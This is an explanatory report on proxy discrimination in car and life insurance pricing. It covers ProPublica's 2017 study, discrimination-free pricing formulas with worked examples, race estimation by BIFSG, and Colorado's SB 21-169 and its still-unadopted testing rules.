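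ProPublica's reporters requested claims data by ZIP code from all fifty states and the District of Columbia, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas provided it, according to *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*. For each ZIP code, the reporters calculated the average loss by dividing insurers' liability payments by the number of insured cars. They compared it with the price each company quoted to one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. For each company, they fitted one curve of price against average loss in minority ZIP codes and another in the rest. If prices depended only on average losses, the two curves would be roughly the same.

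| State | Companies studied | Companies charging over 10% more in minority ZIP codes of similar risk |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 34 | 33 |
| Missouri | 25 | 21 |
| Texas | 18 | 9 |
| California | 21 | 8 |

The gap appeared at every level of risk in Illinois, but only in the riskiest ZIP codes in the other three states. The companies counted are not all independent, because one insurance group may own several of them. California's eight companies all belong to Liberty Mutual, Nationwide or USAA. The California comparison also used the state's category of "underserved" ZIP codes, which reflects low income and uninsured drivers as well as race, so it cannot separate race from poverty.

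ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares two Chicago neighborhoods. Insurers paid out $172 a year per car in East Garfield Park, which is mostly minority, and $216 in Lake View, which is largely white. Geico Casualty quoted a safe 30-year-old driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

Insurers and two of the four regulators rejected the study. California's department objected that one insurer's losses in a ZIP code can differ a lot from the industry average. Illinois called the method incomplete and oversimplified. Texas said it was reviewing the analysis, and Missouri did not answer.

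James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, made the most specific criticism in Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). In his example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and people who drive 5,000 cost $100. Everyone in one ZIP code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a minority ZIP code drives 5,000. An insurer that charged a high-mileage customer $200 in either place would be pricing correctly, but in the minority ZIP code that price would be twice the average loss.

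The reporters replied, in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), that they had compared minority ZIP codes with whiter ones where average losses were similar. This answers Lynch's example but not the underlying problem. Two ZIP codes can have the same average loss because one has dangerous roads and the other has people who drive long distances, and the teacher should pay more where the roads are dangerous. This would explain the results only if minority ZIP codes had riskier roads but drivers who were cheaper to insure than average. For credit, at least, the racial gap in scores that the Federal Trade Commission found suggests the opposite, because a teacher with excellent credit should, if anything, get a bigger discount relative to her neighbors in a minority ZIP code.

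The reporters could test California's objection for only one insurer, Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a filing. Using those losses instead of the state's average raised the gap for its Allied subsidiary from 14% to 21%. But the curves often fit the data poorly. In minority ZIP codes in Illinois, average losses explained only 6% of the variation in Allstate Indemnity's prices. ProPublica took the poor fit as a sign that prices have little to do with risk, but it also makes the size of each company's gap less certain.

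The Illinois figures are also harder to interpret because a 1972 law, passed after Black residents protested against a "color tax," requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury coverage throughout Chicago. Within the city, only eight companies had gaps above 10%. State Farm's gap was 19% statewide and zero in Chicago. Many insurers charged high prices everywhere in the city, which contains a third of the state's minority neighborhoods. The law was meant to help those neighborhoods but may have contributed to the statewide gap.

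The study is good evidence that average losses do not explain the disparities, but weak evidence about any one company's conduct. Better evidence would have required each insurer's losses by ZIP code, which regulators had the chance to collect but did not. Robert Klein, who researched the issue for the NAIC in the 1990s, told ProPublica that insurers opposed collecting loss data and that the association's committee sided with them. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024), published seven years after the study, has the same limitation. It acknowledges that its reporters could not determine whether insurers' past losses justified higher prices in Black neighborhoods.

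### Rival definitions

The trade association PCI also offered a simpler defense in *Insurance Premiums are Based on Risk of Loss*, its reply to the study. Its vice president said that insurers never collect or use race, ethnicity or income in rating. Lynch went further, denying any unfair discrimination, "intentional or unintentional," according to Insurance Journal (2017). Whether he was right depends on what counts as discrimination when nobody has recorded the trait.

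In its oldest sense, proxy discrimination is intentional. A company picks a neutral factor because it knows the factor tracks a forbidden trait. The standard example is redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve Black neighborhoods while claiming other reasons. The Supreme Court used the term this way in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), when it said that firing workers for their pension status could be age discrimination if the employer assumed such workers were older. Insurers benefit from this definition because a company that fits a model to predict claims usually has no racial motive.

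Disparate impact is the broadest standard because it does not depend on motive. Civil rights lawyers can use it in employment, housing and credit cases, but not under state insurance law. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) doubt that it would be very effective against predictive models even if it applied. A defendant can justify a practice by showing that it serves a business need, and a variable that improves the prediction of claims clearly does. The plaintiff must then find an alternative that works as well and harms the group less, which is hard when the model is already the most accurate one available.

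Prince and Schwarcz, both law professors, propose a definition between these two. A neutral practice is proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and its usefulness to the company comes at least partly from that harm. Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which are inherited and greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts early death because it reveals family history, and it would predict nothing if the insurer knew each applicant's genes. The model is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It probably is not doing so on race, even though most of the people who pay more are Black, because membership would predict about as well as before if the insurer knew only each applicant's race.

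The Federal Trade Commission had tested credit scores with the same kind of comparison. In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, Prince (2020) gave state legislators a simpler example, in which shopping at a men's clothing store predicts car accidents because it reveals the customer's gender.

The paper rejects the intentional definition because some laws forbid the use of traits that do predict costs. To protect people with bad test results, Congress barred health insurers from using genetic information, and those people are no better off if a model reaches the same price through their browsing history. The paper also favors a definition narrower than disparate impact, so that an insurer can keep a variable whose correlation with race has nothing to do with why it predicts costs.

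Prince and Schwarcz's most important claim is that a machine learning model finds proxies simply by searching for whatever predicts claims, whereas a person who wants to discriminate has to think of one. If a forbidden trait carries predictive information that no permitted variable measures directly, the model will reconstruct the trait from the data it has. If obvious proxies such as ZIP code are deleted, the model will combine less obvious ones, and nobody may recognize the combination. This argument is strongest for genes and illnesses, which directly cause claims. Race does not cause car accidents, and where it predicts them, it does so because it is correlated with things like traffic and mileage. Prince and Schwarcz accept that an insurer with better data on those things might need the proxy less, but they warn that more data can also make the proxy more accurate.

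Examiners' instructions did not deal with this problem. The NAIC's 2017 handbook for market conduct examinations told examiners to look for "an obvious proxy" for a prohibited characteristic, then check whether the factor was demonstrably related to the risk of loss. A proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense always passes that check because it predicts losses. Prince and Schwarcz found the same gap in the NAIC's 2019 draft guidance on reviewing predictive models, which told regulators to consider whether data were "unfairly discriminatory" but gave them no way to detect a proxy.

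### A price without the proxy effect

A group of actuarial researchers turned the idea into arithmetic. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, start with a claim cost Y, permitted risk factors x and a protected trait d. The most accurate price uses everything:

best-estimate price = E[Y | x, d]

This is the expected cost of a customer with factors x and trait d. It discriminates openly. The obvious remedy is to delete d and fit the model again, which gives the "unaware" price. By a standard rule of probability, that price equals an average of the best-estimate prices:

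unaware price = E[Y | x] = sum over d of E[Y | x, d] × P(d | x)

The last term is the probability that a customer with factors x has trait d. Nobody programmed the model to guess the trait, but fitting it to past claims has the same effect as guessing. The remedy, which *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) also sets out, is to replace the guess with weights that are the same for every customer:

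discrimination-free price = sum over d of E[Y | x, d] × P*(d)

The natural choice for P*(d) is the share of all customers who have the trait.

An invented example shows the difference. An insurer has equal numbers of customers in two ZIP codes, A and B, and may use ZIP code but not group membership.

| | ZIP code A | ZIP code B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers in group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Expected cost, group 1 | $1,300 | $1,200 |
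| Expected cost, group 2 | $900 | $800 |
| Unaware price | $1,220 | $880 |
| Discrimination-free price | $1,100 | $1,000 |

The unaware price in A is 0.8 × 1,300 + 0.2 × 900, or $1,220. In B it is 0.2 × 1,200 + 0.8 × 800, or $880. The discrimination-free prices use a weight of one half for each group, because each makes up half of all customers. The price in A is 0.5 × 1,300 + 0.5 × 900, or $1,100, and the price in B is $1,000.

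Moving a customer from B to A raises the expected cost by $100, whichever group the customer belongs to, but the unaware prices differ by $340. The other $240 comes from group membership, for which address is a proxy. A group 2 customer in A pays $320 more than their expected cost because most of their neighbors belong to group 1.

The insurer can't make this correction without data on the trait. Without that data, it might know only that customers cost an average of $1,220 in A and $880 in B. The costs in the table would produce those averages, but the averages could also arise if the two groups cost the same and A had much worse roads. In that case, the $340 difference would be legitimate and the unaware prices would need no correction. The insurer can't distinguish the two cases from claims records unless they include each customer's group. A study that compares ZIP codes, as ProPublica's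 did, has the same limitation.

The insurer needs the trait only while it builds the model. Prince and Schwarcz recommend an equivalent procedure that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. The insurer fits the model with the trait included, as the Federal Trade Commission did, then enters the trait's population average for every customer when it quotes prices. In this example, it treats everyone as half a member of group 1, which again gives $1,100 and $1,000. The procedure is more complicated for models that multiply their factors, as insurers' models usually do, and the insurer may have to adjust the weights so that total premiums still cover total costs.

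### When a disparity test and a proxy test disagree

Group 1 still pays more under the discrimination-free prices. Four-fifths of its members live in A, so they pay 0.8 × 1,100 + 0.2 × 1,000, or $1,080 on average, while group 2 pays $1,020. This gap of 5.9% includes no proxy effect, compared with a gap of 21.5% under the unaware prices. The remaining $60 difference is due to more of group 1 living where driving costs more.

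A disparity test that compares the groups' average prices and allows gaps of up to 5% will fail this insurer, although a proxy test will pass it. A disparity test can also pass prices that a proxy test would fail. Many disparity tests first control for legitimate risk factors. If the regulator counts ZIP code as one of them, the test compares customers only within A and within B, where neighbors pay the same price whatever their group. Even the unaware prices then pass, although they still include the full $240 proxy effect. A result of "no disparity" therefore means little until the regulator says which controls it allowed.

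An insurer that sets prices by ZIP code can close the gap completely only by charging $1,050 everywhere, which ignores a real difference in cost. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) is part of a line of research that aims directly for equality between groups by training a pricing model against a second model trained to infer the protected trait.

Lindholm and colleagues showed that the conflict arises even when the trait is irrelevant to claims. In their example two permitted factors fully determine the distribution of a customer's claims. The first sets the average claim and the second sets how much claims vary, and both correlate with the protected trait. The sensible price is just the average, which depends on the first factor alone. No one is using a proxy, yet the price violates all three popular criteria of group fairness:

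- Statistical parity requires that prices have the same distribution in every group. It fails because the first factor correlates with the trait.
- Equalized odds requires this among customers with the same actual claims, and it fails for much the same reason.
- Predictive parity requires that, among customers who pay the same price, claims follow the same distribution in every group. It fails because the second factor makes claims more variable in some groups than in others.

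The third failure is less damaging than it sounds, because this price would satisfy a version of predictive parity that compared only average claims, and the paper suggests looking for weaker versions of the criteria. The paper's objection to statistical parity is stronger. Whether a factor correlates with the trait depends on an insurer's customers, so one company might have to drop a factor that its competitor could keep. Similarly, an insurer that uses one model nationally could pass a parity test in one state and fail it in another only because the populations differ.

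Computer scientists had found a related conflict in 2017, when Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed that several fairness criteria generally cannot all hold at once if the groups differ in their underlying rates. A regulator therefore has to choose a criterion before it can choose a test.

### Retesting the Illinois prices

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, ran both kinds of test on ProPublica's quotes from the 34 Illinois companies. With controls for average losses and Chicago location, every company charged more in minority ZIP codes, by $34 to $158 a year on an average premium of $370. The disparity test had a tolerance of 5% of the average premium, about $18.50, and a ratio limit based on the four-fifths rule from employment law. All 34 companies failed the test, though 17 would have passed on the ratio limit alone.

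For the proxy test, Huang and Hooker measured how much the link between price and average loss weakened when they added a marker for minority ZIP codes. Their main contribution is a correction to how audits estimate uncertainty. Audits usually treat the part of a price that a regression can't explain as random noise, but a pricing algorithm always returns the same quote for the same customer. Auditors also tend to treat the regressions with and without race as independent, although both use the same prices. Correcting both assumptions made the estimated uncertainty 92% smaller on average. The number of companies with a statistically significant shift in the link rose from zero to 34, and 16 of those had shifts above 10%, the level Huang and Hooker had chosen as meaningful.

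The correction matters for anyone who runs such a test, but "16 proxy discriminators" is a stronger conclusion than the data support. In a linear regression, the shift equals the estimated racial gap multiplied by a number that depends only on how race and losses are distributed across ZIP codes. All 34 companies share the same ZIP codes, so that number is the same for each, roughly 0.09. The proxy test therefore largely repeats the disparity test. The 10% rule separates the companies because it measures the shift relative to how closely a company's prices follow losses. USAA Casualty exceeded the threshold at 11.5% with a gap of only $35, while Metropolitan Group stayed below it at 9.3% with a gap of $120.

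Testing finished prices can also miss a proxy. In the two-ZIP-code example, the unaware price depends only on ZIP code, so adding group membership to a regression of prices leaves the $340 difference unchanged and the test detects no proxy effect. If the regression uses claim costs instead, adding group membership reduces the difference from $340 to $100, which reveals the effect. The Federal Trade Commission used claims in 2007. A regulator who wants to do the same needs the insurer's records, not just quotes from a website.

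Huang and Hooker call their results an illustration because they had one driver profile, used neighborhood data instead of individual data, and compared losses from 2012 to 2014 with prices from 2017. They also propose reversing the burden of proof. An insurer passes an ordinary significance test when there is too little data to show a problem. Under their rule, it passes only if the data show that its gap is within the tolerance, and if there is too little data to tell, the result is recorded as insufficient information.

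### Accuracy, competition and causes

Removing the proxy effect makes prices less accurate. In the example, the unaware price differs from a customer's expected cost by $128 on average, and the discrimination-free price differs by $200. Customers in B pay $1,000 but cost $880, while customers in A pay $1,100 but cost $1,220. A commissioner who reads "unfairly discriminatory" in its traditional sense of actuarially unjustified could object that B is subsidizing A. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that such prices usually stop matching the average cost of the people who pay them.

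Competition makes the problem worse. If one insurer adopts the discrimination-free prices and a rival keeps the unaware ones, customers in B will leave for the rival's $880. The first insurer keeps the customers in A and loses $120 on each. Because of this adverse selection, companies that followed a voluntary standard would lose money. A rule that binds every insurer in the state removes the rival's advantage, but each company would still prefer customers in B and could aim its advertising at them. Prince and Schwarcz describe insurers responding this way to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal law that limits health insurers to four rating factors.

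Price optimization could also undo the correction. Huang and Hooker cite 2025 economic research in which fair cost models did not necessarily lead to fair prices, because insurers respond to demand as well as cost. Other work they cite suggests that companies expecting a rule requiring equal outcomes invest less in accurate models, which can hurt the groups the rule is meant to protect.

A different objection is that the discrimination-free price corrects too little. The formula accepts each customer's address as given. If so many members of group 1 live in A because of past redlining, the remaining $60 is also an effect of discrimination. Some researchers have tried to separate the routes by which a trait affects a price, so that a regulator could allow some and forbid others. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) cites such work by Araiza Iturria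 and colleagues. The approach is more precise about what counts as unfair, but it requires an agreed causal diagram, and insurers and civil rights groups are unlikely to agree on one. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) takes up another practical difficulty, how to combine corrections when the law protects several traits.

Two of Prince and Schwarcz's other proposals need no racial data. Regulators could require a plausible causal story for a model's most important variables. A life insurer that analyzes photographs could explain why stained teeth, a sign of smoking, predict early death, but would struggle to explain why hairstyle does. But people are good at inventing causal stories. Alternatively, a state could forbid every rating factor it has not approved, as California does for car insurance. In the 2017 study, California had the smallest share of companies with large gaps, and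 Illinois, which has no general ban on excessive or discriminatory car insurance rates, had the largest. That fits the case for approved lists, though the study measured the two states differently. Insurers limited to approved factors would also lose much of what machine learning offers, and Prince and Schwarcz doubt that many legislatures would adopt such lists.

The statistical remedy requires data on race, which most states forbid insurers to collect. These bans were meant to prevent discrimination, but they now also keep insurers from measuring it. Critics quoted in The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* (2024) want insurers to account for race explicitly. Prince and Schwarcz expect that a state that required this would face a constitutional challenge for making companies treat race as a variable. They also worry that insurers might be tempted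 to use race if they learned how well it predicts claims.

Auditors can estimate race from names and addresses, but Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, find that using these estimates in place of recorded race biases the measured gap between groups. Neither a larger sample nor Huang and Hooker's corrected formulas remove that bias.

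## Colorado's law and its missing test, 2021 to 2026

Colorado has gone further than any other state toward making insurers measure proxy discrimination in their models. In 2021 its legislature passed SB 21-169, which forbids insurers to use outside data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate and orders the insurance commissioner to write rules on how to test for such discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance published a complete draft of a test for life insurers in September 2023, but as of December 2026 it has not adopted that test or any other.

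### What the law forbids

Consumer groups supported the bill largely because of how insurers use credit records and similar data. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) objects to prices that depend on "highly questionable socioeconomic data" such as credit history, education and occupation. A review quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* found that basic car coverage cost an average of $592 a year for a driver with excellent credit and $1,020 for one with poor credit, even if the driver with poor credit had a perfect driving record.

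Colorado's law, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021), prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating by race, color, ethnic or national origin, religion, disability, sex, gender identity, gender expression or sexual orientation. It also prohibits them from using external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), or any model that draws on them, in a way that discriminates unfairly on any of these grounds. ECDIS include credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits, home ownership, education, occupation and court records. The Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition protested to a House committee in May 2021 that legislators had removed disability from the bill (Colorado General Assembly, 2021), but the final law includes it.

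Both prohibitions cover marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims and health insurers' decisions about which treatments to authorize. The law therefore applies to claims models that never appear in a rate filing. It exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies. Life insurers don't have to test the medical and family history they have always used, unless they feed it into a model that also uses outside data.

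The law's effect depends on its definition of unfair discrimination. Under the traditional standard, a price difference is fair if claims data support it. Under SB 21-169, using outside data or a model is unfairly discriminatory, whatever the insurer's motive, if three conditions hold. The data or model must correlate with a protected trait, the use must result in a "disproportionately negative outcome" for the group, and that outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice," including losses and underwriting costs. According to *Insurers Need to Do Their Homework*, a guide to the statute by the law firm Carlton Fields, this definition was a response to industry concerns. The law would prohibit disparate impact if not for the third condition, which lets insurers defend many disparities by pointing to losses.

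The legislature didn't define "reasonable correlation" and left the commissioner to choose between two plausible readings that can lead to opposite results. In the earlier two-ZIP-code example, the insurer's "unaware" prices differ by $340, although living in A adds only $100 to anyone's expected cost. On average, group 1 pays $1,152 and costs the insurer $1,280, while group 2 pays $948 and costs $820. A regulator who compares each group's premiums with its losses will find nothing wrong, because group 1 pays less than it costs. A regulator who asks whether ZIP code affects prices more than it affects losses will object to $240 of the $340.

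The law also set out how the commissioner must write the rules. The Division must hold public meetings with insurers, agents and consumer representatives before it regulates any type of insurance, with separate meetings for different types. The rules must establish ways for an insurer to show, "to the extent practicable," that it has tested its data and models. They must give insurers a reasonable period to fix a model that fails, and let them use data and models that the Division has already assessed and cleared. The commissioner must also consider any effect on solvency. No rule could take effect before January 1, 2023, but the legislature set no deadline for finishing the rules.

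The missing deadline matters because the ban on discriminatory data applies only "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner." The general ban has no such condition, and the commissioner may examine any insurer's models, so Colorado could probably bring a case without a testing rule. But the Division would then have to persuade a court to accept a reading of "reasonable correlation" that it had not published in advance.

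### Governance first

The Division began with underwriting in life insurance. It held its first meeting on February 17, 2022, according to its invitation, *You're Invited*. At the second meeting, officials said that insurers had to test their models, but that the Division was not suggesting the models had problems, according to Carlton Fields' *The Picture Becomes Clearer as Colorado Holds Second Stakeholder Meeting*. At a meeting in July, officials announced a survey of life insurers and a request for data. The industry's trade association, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), brought its own proposed regulation to that meeting, according to Carlton Fields' *The Colorado Division of Insurance Continues to Navigate Life Insurer's Use*.

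In February 2023 the Division proposed a governance rule, covering how insurers organize and document their oversight of models. Morelli reported in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* that Brian Bayerle, an ACLI actuary, called the approach "extremely prescriptive" and the required detail unworkable. The final version, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect on November 14, 2023, a little over two years after the statute.

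Under the regulation, a life insurer that uses ECDIS must make its board or a board committee responsible for overseeing that use. The insurer must also set up a group that includes lawyers, actuaries and data scientists, and keep an inventory of every data source and model, with version numbers, purposes and outputs. It must monitor models for drift, which is a loss of accuracy as conditions change, and give customers who receive an adverse decision enough information to take "meaningful action." The insurer remains responsible for compliance even if a vendor supplies the data or the model. An insurer that uses no outside data can instead file a statement saying so, signed by an officer. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001* explains the procedure.

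The statute protects nine traits, but the regulation requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only "with respect to race." One likely reason is that there is an established way to estimate race from names and addresses, and nothing comparable for religion or disability. Five years after legislators restored disability to the bill, no rule requires insurers to check their models for discrimination against disabled people.

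On August 20, 2025, the Division finalized an amended regulation that also covers car insurers and health plans, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. It took effect on October 15 and names telematics, the driving data that an insurer collects from a device or phone, as ECDIS. The Division removed an earlier draft's definition of an "adverse decision" as anything short of the most favorable treatment. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025), a professional association, had pointed out that this could include a life insurance applicant who missed a fast-track decision but got a better risk class through ordinary review. The Division kept a requirement that a health care provider be ultimately responsible when a health insurer uses a model to deny or modify a request for treatment, although the Academy had asked the Division to delete it because it seemed to shift responsibility away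 from the insurer.

A small change in wording may have narrowed life insurers' duty to remedy unfair discrimination. In 2023, they had to remedy it "if detected" and document any testing they had done. The amended text, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, requires them to remedy discrimination detected "through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division." No such requirements exist, so nothing currently triggers that duty. An insurer that found discrimination through its own testing could argue that the regulation did not require it to act, though it might still be violating the statute.

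### The draft test of 2023

The Colorado Division of Insurance released the draft test on September 27, 2023, and accepted comments until October 26, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The Division's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* would have required life insurers to report their first results on April 1, 2024, using data through the end of 2023, and to repeat the testing every year.

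An insurer would first estimate the race or ethnicity of everyone who had applied since it began using ECDIS, using the categories Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and White. It would then run two regressions, one on its decisions to approve or deny applicants and one on its premiums.

| | Approvals | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Approved or denied | Premium per $1,000 of coverage |
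| Method | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
| Permitted controls | Policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender, tobacco use | The same |
| Statistical screen | p-value below 0.05 for a group | The same |
| Size that triggers more testing | Approval rate differs by 5 percentage points or more | Premium at least 5% above the average for all policies |

In the approval test, p is an applicant's chance of approval, and the insurer fits the equation

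log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + effects of the controls + b₁ × Hispanic + b₂ × Black + b₃ × Asian or Pacific Islander

Each of the last three variables is 1 for members of its group and 0 for everyone else, so each b compares that group with White applicants who have the same age, tobacco use and so on. The insurer converts a statistically significant b into percentage points and stops testing if the difference is under five points.

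### Estimating race from a name and an address

The method the draft prescribed is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. It starts with the racial makeup of everyone who has a given surname, then updates those shares using the person's first name and neighborhood:

P(race | surname, first name, place) = P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

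The formula assumes that, within a racial group, names and addresses are unrelated. Here is a calculation for one applicant, with invented figures:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 60% | 35% | 3% | 2% |
| People with this first name, per 10,000 in the group | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| People living in this neighborhood, per million in the group | 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
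| Product of the three | 4,800 | 10,500 | 150 | 100 |
| Estimated probability | 30.9% | 67.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is White, but adding the first name and address makes the probability that the applicant is Black 67.5%. Even if these probabilities are exactly right, an insurer that records all such applicants as Black will misclassify about a third of them. The draft called for variables that are either 0 or 1, but gave no rule for converting 67.5% into 0 or 1. In its comments, the American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned that the choice of rule, and the choice between 2010 and 2020 census data, could change whether an insurer appeared to discriminate.

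Error rates vary by group. The economist Ioan Voicu added first names to an older method that estimated race from surnames and addresses, and in 2018 he tested both methods on mortgage applicants who had reported their own race. The older method performed worst for Black applicants. Adding first names helped most for that group, though the overall improvement was small. Voicu also found that the errors barely biased estimates of racial gaps in mortgage pricing and approval. That result may not hold for other decisions, because the size of the bias depends on how the errors relate to the decisions being tested.

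Suppose a life insurer has 1,000 Black and 3,000 White applicants, and denies 20% of the Black applicants and 12% of the White applicants, a gap of eight points. BIFSG labels 1,000 applicants as Black, 300 of whom are White, and 3,000 as White, 300 of whom are Black. If these errors are unrelated to the insurer's decisions, the insurer will appear to deny 17.6% of the people labeled Black and 12.8% of those labeled White. The measured gap is 4.8 points, just under the draft's limit, so the insurer passes.

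The bias can also make a gap look larger than it is. BIFSG relies on addresses, and an insurer's model may rely on data that vary by neighborhood, such as home ownership. Suppose the insurer denies 20% of the people labeled Black, whatever their actual race, and 12% of those labeled White. The measured gap is eight points, but the true gap is 4.8. More data won't remove the bias in either case, as Xin, Hooker and Huang found in their study of audits that use estimated race.

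### Would the draft have found a proxy?

The premium test can also be applied to the ZIP code example if its prices are treated as premium rates and there is assumed to be nothing to control for. Under the discrimination-free prices, the insurer passes, because the draft compares a group's premium with the average for all policies. That average is $1,050, and group 1 pays $1,080, or 2.9% more. Group 1 also pays 5.9% more than group 2, which would be a failure if the draft compared premiums with what White customers pay.

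The comparison is lenient because group 1's own premiums raise the average. A group that makes up half of an insurer's customers would have to pay 10.5% more than everyone else to reach the threshold, while a group that makes up 5% would reach it at about 5.3%. The drafters may not have intended this, because the next lines of the draft refer to "the difference in premium rate." If that means the $60 difference between the groups, which is 5.7% of the average, the insurer fails the test.

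The unaware prices fail under either reading, because group 1 pays 9.7% more than the average. The insurer would then have to find the variable responsible by fitting a regression with every variable it uses, including traditional ones like medical history, and fitting it again with estimated race added. If the coefficient of any ECDIS variable differed between the two regressions, that variable and any model using it would be unfairly discriminatory under the draft.

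This test looks like the Federal Trade Commission's method for credit scores, except that the draft had insurers predict their own decisions instead of claims. In the ZIP code example, adding race would therefore leave the coefficient on ZIP code unchanged, and a variable with a $240 proxy effect would pass the test.

The follow-up test would have missed a proxy in an insurer's formula if the regression could reproduce that formula exactly. For a real insurer, it would more likely have flagged nearly every outside variable, because a regression only approximates a complicated pricing formula and adding almost any variable slightly changes the other coefficients. In a logistic regression, they can change even if the new variable is unrelated to the others. The draft allowed no tolerance, so a change in the third decimal place would have counted as unfair discrimination. The Academy raised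 the same objection, noting that regressions estimate all their coefficients jointly.

The draft also did not use losses at any stage, so it could not show, as the statute requires, whether an outcome exceeded its "reasonable correlation" to losses. There was a practical reason to omit them, since a life insurer may wait decades to learn whether it charged a 30-year-old the right price. An insurer could compare its models' predictions with deaths among past customers, but the Division would have had to design a different test for that.

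Small insurers would have passed the draft's test too easily. Suppose a company approves 90% of 270 White applicants and 80% of 30 Black applicants. The 10-point gap is twice the draft's limit, but it isn't statistically significant with so few people, so testing stops and the company passes. The Academy asked what such companies should do. Under Huang and Hooker's proposed rule, the result would be "insufficient information" instead of a pass.

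The actuaries also asked why insurers could control for tobacco use but not for health history. If one racial group has more diabetes, for example, and the insurer charges diabetics more, the draft's regression would attribute the difference in premiums to race. The omission would not by itself have led to a finding of discrimination, because the insurer would then have had to run the follow-up test, which does include medical variables. But it would have required many insurers to run that test, which was the weakest part of the draft.

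The draft required the insurer to take reasonable steps "immediately" after a finding and to run more tests to show that those steps had worked. It did not specify whether removing a variable or refitting the model with race included would count as a fix. It also lacked the list of pre-cleared data and models that the statute calls for.

### Competing drafts

The Division did not publish a corrected version. *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that ACLI instead presented its own draft on June 17, 2024. The industry's draft let insurers choose how to estimate race, with guidance from frequently asked questions that the Division would publish. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the flexibility but doubted that Colorado had enough life insurance applications for a regression to find anything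 once an insurer separated them by product and type of underwriting.

If insurers can choose between methods that give different answers, some may choose the one that gives the smallest gap, and the Division will struggle to compare companies. The letter doesn't discuss this drawback of flexibility. The Academy's suggestion that insurers run several methods and report the range would reduce the problem if the Division required it.

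At a meeting on September 3, participants argued that premiums were a poor outcome to test because life insurers base them on many factors outside their models. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed and asked ACLI to update its draft. The argument has some force, since testing the model's own output would show more directly what the model does. But the statute covers pricing, and customers pay the premium regardless of which part of the process produced it.

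By 2025 the Division was also working on car insurance, where loss data arrive quickly enough to use. Unlike the life draft, its template for collecting data from insurers covered claims as well as premiums. The American Academy of Actuaries wrote in its *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025), "Unfair discrimination cannot be determined by analyzing premium independent from losses."

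The rest of that letter lists reasons why matching premiums to losses is hard. A six-month policy sold in July covers accidents that happen after the data end. Injury claims can take years to settle. One company may express a discount as a factor of 0.8 for people who qualify and 1 for those who don't, while another expresses the same discount as 1 and 1.25. Driver age may be a separate rating factor, an input to a model, or both. Actuaries deal with these problems routinely, and the committee offered to help. The problems explain why a test would take time to design but don't show that one is impossible.

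### The waiver

Regulation 10-1-1 required life insurers to file their first full annual reports, including a description of their testing, on December 1, 2024. Insurers asked the Division what to write, since it had never told them which tests to run. On October 18, the Division answered with Bulletin B-10.004, which excused them from describing any quantitative tests that year but left all other requirements in place.

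The Division reissued the bulletin on October 22, 2025, and extended the waiver to the reports due that December. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited the waiver to those two years and required later reports to describe the tests.

That expectation ended less than eight months later, when the Division reissued the bulletin again on June 10, 2026, three weeks before the first full reports from car and health insurers were due. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the waiver now covers life, car and health insurance, and lasts for each until the Division adopts a testing rule for it. The life insurers' third annual reports, due on December 1, 2026, therefore did not have to describe any quantitative tests either.

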